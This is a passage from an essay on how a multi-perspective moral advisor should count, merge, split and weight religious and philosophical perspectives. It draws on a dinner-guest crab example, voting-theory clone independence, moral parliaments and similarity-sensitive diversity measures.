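The Protestant study gives the rule some support. With a guide, models averaged +0.82 on the agreed questions, higher than on any of the six families in the failed version. But Kadous and colleagues changed the questions as well as the guide, so this comparison can't isolate the guide's effect. A better test would keep the original 100 scenarios and give the model each family's own guide. If the Methodist score then rose to the Lutheran level, the shared guide was probably the problem, but if it stayed low,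 the Methodist scenarios may have been harder.

A builder who follows the rule still has to choose which schools to consult, and if there are seven, the advisor has to generate seven answers before the user sees one. The rule also depends on how specific the advice is. Every tradition in the Protestant study could probably accept "Be a gracious guest and follow your conscience", but a guest who followed it might either eat the crab or leave it. Merging should therefore require advice specific enough to settle whether the guest eats the crab. A school that doesn't address a question hasn't agreed with the others, so the advisor should leave it out of the merged label.

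### Different reasons behind shared advice

Merging perspectives because they give the same advice can hide their reasons, which often determine what each tradition would advise if the facts changed. A utilitarian who worries about farm animals and a Hindu who reveres cows may both refuse beef offered by a friend. If the friend then explains that the beef was grown from cells in a laboratory and no cow died for it, the utilitarian's main objection disappears, but the Hindu's may not. A user who had been told only that both perspectives advise against eating the beef couldn't have predicted this difference, and would have had little to say if the friend had asked why.

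One argument for merging perspectives is that people often need to agree on what to do more than on why. In the late 1940s the philosopher Jacques Maritain described how people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of human rights for UNESCO. They said they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and argues that they let people settle a particular case without first settling their deepest disputes. A guest deciding whether to eat the food they have been served may want only to settle that case.

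This is a good defense for a user who needs a decision tonight, but a weaker one for someone using the advisor to learn how to reason. For that second user, Kantians and rule consequentialists would deserve separate entries even if Parfit was right that they condemn the same acts.

A builder can merge the advice without merging the reasons. In the Protestant module, the judges' guidance cites each tradition's own document for every claim, even though all seven traditions give the same advice. An advisor could likewise list Hanafis and Ja'faris under one heading, "Don't eat the crab," with each school's reason on a separate line. If the guest then asks about shrimp, the advisor has to split the heading, because Ja'faris allow shrimp and some Hanafis don't.

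## How the choice of unit changes counts and weights

When an advisor writes that "four of five perspectives agree", the number depends on how its builder divided the list. Suppose a builder asks eight communities about the crab: Jews, Hanafis, Ja'faris, Chinese Buddhists who have taken the *Brahma Net* precepts, Catholics, Lutherans, Anglicans and Baptists. Jewish law, the two Islamic schools and the Buddhist precepts all rule it out, and none of the four churches does. These two rosters cover exactly the same communities:

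| Roster | Against eating the crab | No objection | What the advisor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judaism, Hanafi law, Ja'fari law, Chinese Buddhism | Western Christianity | Four of five advise against it |
| B | Judaism, Hanafi and Ja'fari law, Chinese Buddhism | Catholic, Lutheran, Anglican, Baptist | Four of seven allow it |

Both reports are accurate. The builder of roster A merged the churches because they give the same advice, but separated the Islamic schools because they rely on different authorities. The builder of roster B did the reverse. It is reasonable to group traditions by advice or by authority, but a builder who switches between the two tests can get almost any majority.

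Using one test throughout is of limited help. Giving each authority its own entry produces a tie, four to four. Giving each distinct piece of advice one entry produces a count of one to one, as it would on any question with two answers. The second test is a good way to organize an answer, but it makes the count uninformative.

If four entries are against the crab and the one dissenting entry is split into k versions, the share against it is 4/(4 + k), which is 80% for one version, 50% for four and 44% for five. Unanimity is less sensitive to the choice of unit. If every entry gives the same advice, merging entries can't change that, and splitting them can change it only by exposing a disagreement that was already there.

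### My Favourite Theory

Philosophers faced the same difficulty when they asked what to do if you are unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, write that apart from some early Catholic theologians, almost nobody seriously considered this question until the end of the twentieth century. The simplest proposal is to follow whichever theory you find most probable. It is usually called My Favourite Theory, a name Gustafsson describes as disparaging.

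Suppose a dinner guest doesn't want the crab and is tempted to invent a shellfish allergy. The guest gives consequentialism a probability of 40%, Kantianism 35% and virtue ethics 25%. Consequentialism recommends the lie, which spares the friend's feelings and harms nobody. Kantianism forbids it, and virtue ethics, as the guest understands it, allows either choice. Under My Favourite Theory, the guest should lie.

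The guest then notices that consequentialism has several versions. One counts only human welfare, a second adds mammals and birds, a third adds all vertebrates, and a fourth adds every animal that can suffer. The guest finds them equally plausible, so each gets 10%. All four still recommend the lie, but Kantianism is now the favourite at 35%, so the guest must tell the truth. Newberry and Ord give a more extreme case, in which someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism but divides that confidence among ten versions at 9% each. Egoism, at 10%, is then the favourite, and the person may have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

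Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) proposes counting two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they require different actions. This prevents a theory from being split into versions that make no practical difference. The motive is sensible because "consequentialism" alone is too general to guide action, so a person can follow only a more specific version.

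The test is very strict because it requires certainty. Nearly everyone will at some point make a choice that affects an animal, so the guest's four versions of consequentialism count as four theories and Kantianism remains the favourite. If the guest were certain never to make such a choice again, the four versions would count as one theory, consequentialism would become the favourite, and the guest should lie about the allergy. It is hard to see why the ethics of lying to a friend should depend on whether one expects to make choices that affect animals.

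Merging theories more freely isn't a solution either, as Newberry and Ord's main example shows. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, and divides her confidence among four views:

| View | Confidence | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals' welfare matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
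| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, which Kira is 60% sure is wrong. Someone might combine the three welfare views into "utilitarianism", which would have 80% of Kira's credence, but the combined theory would recommend three different dinners.

A different rule, My Favourite Option, avoids the problem by adding up the probability that each option is permissible. Kira's linguine gets 30% + 20% = 50%, more than either alternative. In the allergy case, lying gets 40% + 25% = 65% and telling the truth gets 35% + 25% = 60%, however many versions of consequentialism there are. But the rule ignores how much is at stake. On the human-centered view, Kira's choice affects only a little of her pleasure, while on two of the other views, it involves the slaughter of beings that matter. A rule that also weighs the stakes, called maximizing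 expected choiceworthiness, would probably recommend the curry. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this rule. Its recommendations don't depend on how the theories are divided, but it needs a common scale for comparing, say, a broken prohibition with a clam's suffering, and philosophers have no agreed way to build one.

### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have a precise test for this kind of manipulation. Nicolaus Tideman introduced it in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) with a story about running for class treasurer at twelve. His opponent was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

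Tideman defines candidates as clones if every voter ranks them together, with no other candidate in between. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. Plurality voting, in which each person names one candidate, fails this test because the clones' supporters split their votes among them.

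The Borda count fails in the opposite direction. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three of five voters want to eat the crab and two want to refuse, so eating wins. Now someone divides refusing into "decline" and "decline and explain why", and everyone prefers the shorter refusal:

- Three voters rank eat, decline, decline and explain.
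- Two voters rank decline, decline and explain, eat.

Eating gets 3 × 2 = 6 points. Declining gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and wins, although three of the five voters would still rather eat.

Instant-runoff voting passes Tideman's test. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, so most of Charlotte's supporters would presumably have helped elect Michelle. The Schulze method and Tideman's own ranked pairs method also pass, given suitable rules for ties. Approval voting, in which people approve as many candidates as they like, passes if voters treat clones alike. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a version of the Borda count. They correct its sensitivity to clones by giving each option a size, which is divided when the option is split.

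Adopting one of these rules isn't enough to solve the advisor's problem, because the rules protect against duplicate candidates but not duplicate voters. Under My Favourite Theory, theories compete like candidates, so splitting one hurts its chances of winning. When an advisor counts how many perspectives agree, each perspective has a vote, so splitting one gives it more votes. Instant-runoff voting would stop a builder from changing the result by listing two ways to decline the crab, but not by listing four churches.

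### Seats in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested treating moral theories as parties in a parliament, though he called the idea a metaphor. Newberry and Ord developed it into a more definite proposal, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises, then vote on what you should do.

Newberry and Ord want the delegates to believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with small parties, because every vote against it lowers its chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which keeps the bargaining but avoids the risk of choosing something almost nobody supports. They expect Kira's parliament to settle on the lentil curry, which few delegates would put first but none would strongly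 oppose.

Splitting a theory leaves its number of seats unchanged, because the versions share the seats it already had. Newberry and Ord point out that it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten versions have 9 each, if all ten have the same view of the choice. It makes a large difference if every label gets an equal number of seats. The guest who is considering the lie about an allergy shows the contrast:

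| Rule | Consequentialism as one theory | Split into four versions |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Wins, 40% to 35% | Loses, 10% each to 35% |
| Seats by probability | 40% of seats | 40% of seats |
| Equal seats for each label | 33% of seats | 67% of seats |

An advisor that counts perspectives uses the rule in the bottom row. The rule is hard to avoid because a builder usually has no probabilities to start from and giving each entry one vote looks neutral.

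Allocating seats by probability doesn't remove the problem completely. If the four versions of consequentialism each prefer a slightly different excuse for skipping the crab, delegates who expect the lottery to decide have little reason to agree on one. Four excuses with 10% each give the same total chance of a lie as one excuse with 40%. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the Kantians' 35% could win. Deciding by instant runoff would fix this.

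Counting can also mislead when nobody disputes the roster. Newberry and Ord give an abstract version of a problem from voting theory known as Condorcet's paradox, which could easily arise at dinner. Suppose three perspectives with equal weight rank the guest's options as follows:

- Eat both dishes, then only the beef, then neither.
- Eat only the beef, then neither, then both.
- Eat neither, then both, then only the beef (because it is rude to single out one of the host's dishes).

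Two of the three perspectives prefer eating both to eating only the beef, two prefer eating only the beef to eating neither, and two prefer eating neither to eating both. An advisor could therefore truthfully report, for each option, that most perspectives prefer it to one of the others.

### The worldviews in Rethink Priorities' tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a moral parliament tool for donors. Users choose worldviews, give each a number of delegates, and see how the parliament would divide money among up to 19 imaginary charities. Each worldview is a set of scores, most between 0 and 1, that cover which creatures matter, whether future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, which goods have value, and how much risk is acceptable.

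Defining worldviews by scores makes their assumptions visible. The tool's Kantian worldview assigns full moral weight to humans and none to other animals, which matches Kant's view but not Korsgaard's. A user who disagrees can change the number. Rethink Priorities warns that this format may suit deontologists poorly, since they tend to ask whether an act is permissible rather than how much value it has.

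The menu divides consequentialism much more finely than other theories. It includes total, person-affecting, welfarist and negative versions of consequentialism, but only one version of Kantianism. This isn't a problem when users assign delegates by probability. But Rethink Priorities also ran the parliament with equal representation for every worldview, where each additional version gives consequentialism more votes.

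Its model of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, handles this better. In a 2019 survey, 67% of the movement's respondents identified most with utilitarianism and 3.5% with deontology. The model gives utilitarians two-thirds of the seats and divides those seats among versions of utilitarianism, with a quarter going to negative utilitarians. Adding another version would leave the utilitarian total at two-thirds. But the tool's My Favorite Theory setting follows the single worldview with the most delegates, so dividing the largest one further could change the result.

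The labels also need checking against the scores, because a builder who compared only names and descriptions could easily merge the wrong entries. For example, a page of the Rethink Priorities tool describes Total Welfarist Consequentialism as aiming to minimize everyone's unhappiness, which sounds more like negative utilitarianism.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool, for healthcare, with six worldviews: Utilitarian, Libertarian, Capabilities, Social Engineer, Rule of Rescue and Redress Past Inequalities. Some are general theories, while the Rule of Rescue is the single principle that people in immediate danger come first. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that when all six had equal seats, maximizing expected choiceworthiness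 gave slightly more than half of an infectious-disease budget to vaccine projects. Adding more utilitarians and social engineers increased that share, though perhaps less than one might expect.

Another of the tool's eight methods, maximin, picks the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview. Adding an exact copy of a worldview doesn't change the result, because the copy is exactly as satisfied as the original. But a single extreme worldview can control the outcome even if hardly anyone holds it, so a builder still has to decide which worldviews to include.

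### A count that allows for similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure biodiversity. Most of their indices treat all species as equally different, so six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, propose a family of measures that takes similarity into account. The version they call order 2 is:

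D = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the community that belongs to species i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between species i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The sum covers every pair, including each species paired with itself, and equals the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. D is the reciprocal of this sum. A community of five equally abundant species with nothing in common has a D of 5.

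Merging two identical species leaves D unchanged, and splitting a species into two nearly identical ones changes it only slightly. In one of their examples, biologists reclassify a species that makes up 60% of a community as two species with 30% each. D rises from 2.2 to 3.6 by the order-2 formula if the new species have nothing in common, but only to 2.3 if their similarity is 0.9.

Leinster and Cobbold apply their measures to butterflies, coral and gut microbes. The following applications to moral perspectives are original calculations, not theirs. Take three perspectives with equal weight, two of them 0.9 similar and the third unlike both:

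Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.9) / 9 = 4.8/9 ≈ 0.533

D = 1/0.533 ≈ 1.9

The three labels count as about 1.9 perspectives. Removing one of the similar pair would raise the count to 2, because two-thirds of the weight would no longer be on nearly the same view. So adding a perspective to a roster can make it less diverse. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) makes the general point that once similarity is taken into account, equal shares do not maximize diversity. Here, keeping all three perspectives but giving the similar pair 25% each and the third 50% raises the count to about 2.05.

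The seven Protestant traditions that Kadous and colleagues compared gave identical concrete advice on 78% of questions, so any two of them agreed at least that often. With equal weights, and with agreement as the measure of similarity:

Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ ≥ (7 × 1 + 42 × 0.78) / 49 ≈ 0.811

D ≤ 1/0.811 ≈ 1.23

By this measure, the seven traditions count as at most about 1.23 perspectives, but the figure depends on the choice of questions. Ten more questions on which every tradition disagreed with every other would have raised the maximum to about 1.43.

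The count also depends on what "similar" means. Leinster and Cobbold accept this for species and give the example of malaria parasite strains, which look almost identical across the whole genome but would show important differences if compared only on the part that the immune system responds to. Likewise, if Parfit was right, Kantians and rule consequentialists would have a similarity near 1 for their advice and a much lower one for their reasons.

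There is no agreed scale for how similar moral perspectives are, so an advisor shouldn't tell users that it consulted "1.9 perspectives". I think D is more useful to someone building a roster. If adding three labels barely raises D, the builder has mostly added names rather than new perspectives. D doesn't measure which side of a question has more support, so it can't replace the claim that most perspectives agree.

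### Equal, adherent-based and nested weights

Any claim about "most" perspectives needs weights, even if the builder never chose them. Equal weights give each entry the same share. Adherent-based weights give each entry a share proportional to its number of followers. Nested weights divide the total equally among religions, then divide each religion's share among its schools.

The choice can change the headline result of a benchmark. FaithfulBench's scores for users who didn't mention their faith were highest for Buddhism and lowest for Sunni Islam. Averaging six of the entries (leaving out Taoism and the secular sage, whose followers are hard to count) gives three quite different results:

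| Weighting | Christians' share | Buddhists' share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 17% | +0.12 |
| Nested | 25% | 25% | +0.16 |
| By adherents | 54% | 7% | +0.02 |

These averages are also original calculations. The adherent row uses rough populations of 1.8 billion Sunnis, 1.4 billion Catholics, 800 million Protestants, 320 million Buddhists, 260 million Eastern Christians and 15 million Jews. The models do somewhat well when every tradition counts equally but hardly well at all when traditions are weighted by number of adherents, mainly because the tradition with the best score is fairly small.

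Splitting a tradition doesn't change its total weight if weights are based on adherents, since dividing Protestants into seven groups doesn't increase the number of Protestants. Such weights suit an advisor that aims to show what people around the world believe. But with these figures, one Catholic entry has more than 90 times the weight of the Jewish one, so Jewish law would almost never affect a summary. Members of a tradition also don't always agree with its rules, as the Jews who served crab at the Cincinnati banquet showed. The numbers become less reliable as the unit gets smaller, because many Muslims don't identify with a law school and there are no membership records for Kantianism.

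Under nested weights, splitting a school changes the weights of other schools only within the same religion. In the example of the eight communities and the crab, equal weights produce a tie. Nested weights give Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Christianity 25% each, so 75% of the weight is against eating the crab. Adding ten more churches would not change that figure.

Nesting limits the distortion from uneven splitting, but the builder still has to choose the groups at the top. If Judaism, Christianity and Islam formed a single Abrahamic group beside Buddhism, the share against the crab would rise to 83%. Nesting also doesn't correct for schools left off the roster, which has no Malikis or Hanbalis, who allow crab. Adding them and giving the four Islamic schools equal parts of Islam's 25% would lower the original figure from 75% to 62.5%.

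### Religions first, and schools where they differ

An advisor can use the same structure to display its answer without calculating any weights. It lists each religion once and adds a second level only if the religion's schools or communities give different advice. For the beef and crab, the answer might look like this:

- Judaism: Don't eat the crab. Eat the beef only if the slaughter, inspection and cooking met the requirements of Jewish law.
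- Islam: The schools disagree about the crab.
  - Hanafis and Ja'faris forbid it.
  - Malikis and Hanbalis allow it.
  - Shafi'is are divided.
- Christianity: There is no general rule against either dish, but some churches have their own.
  - Catholics avoid the beef on Fridays in Lent.
  - Ethiopian Orthodox Christians traditionally avoid the crab.
  - Seventh-day Adventists may refuse both.
- Buddhism: The answer depends on which precepts the guest has taken.
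  - The *Brahma Net* precepts rule out both dishes.
  - The five basic precepts forbid killing but don't mention eating meat.

The second level would change with the question. Beef from a Christian butcher, for instance, would divide the Islamic schools differently.

This display keeps the number of churches from affecting how much space Christianity gets, and it lets Malikis find their school's ruling. Headings based on the advice would work better for a guest with no religion who wants to compare reasons, because Malikis and Catholics both allow the crab but appear in different places here. Some people also don't fit a tree of religions and schools, such as the many Chinese Buddhists who combine Chan with Pure Land practice.

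The opening line for each religion can raise the same counting problem within that religion. Whether "Most churches allow crab" is true depends on whether the Baptists count as one church or dozens. "There is no general rule against it, but some churches have their own" gives the guest the same practical information and stays true however anyone divides the Baptists.
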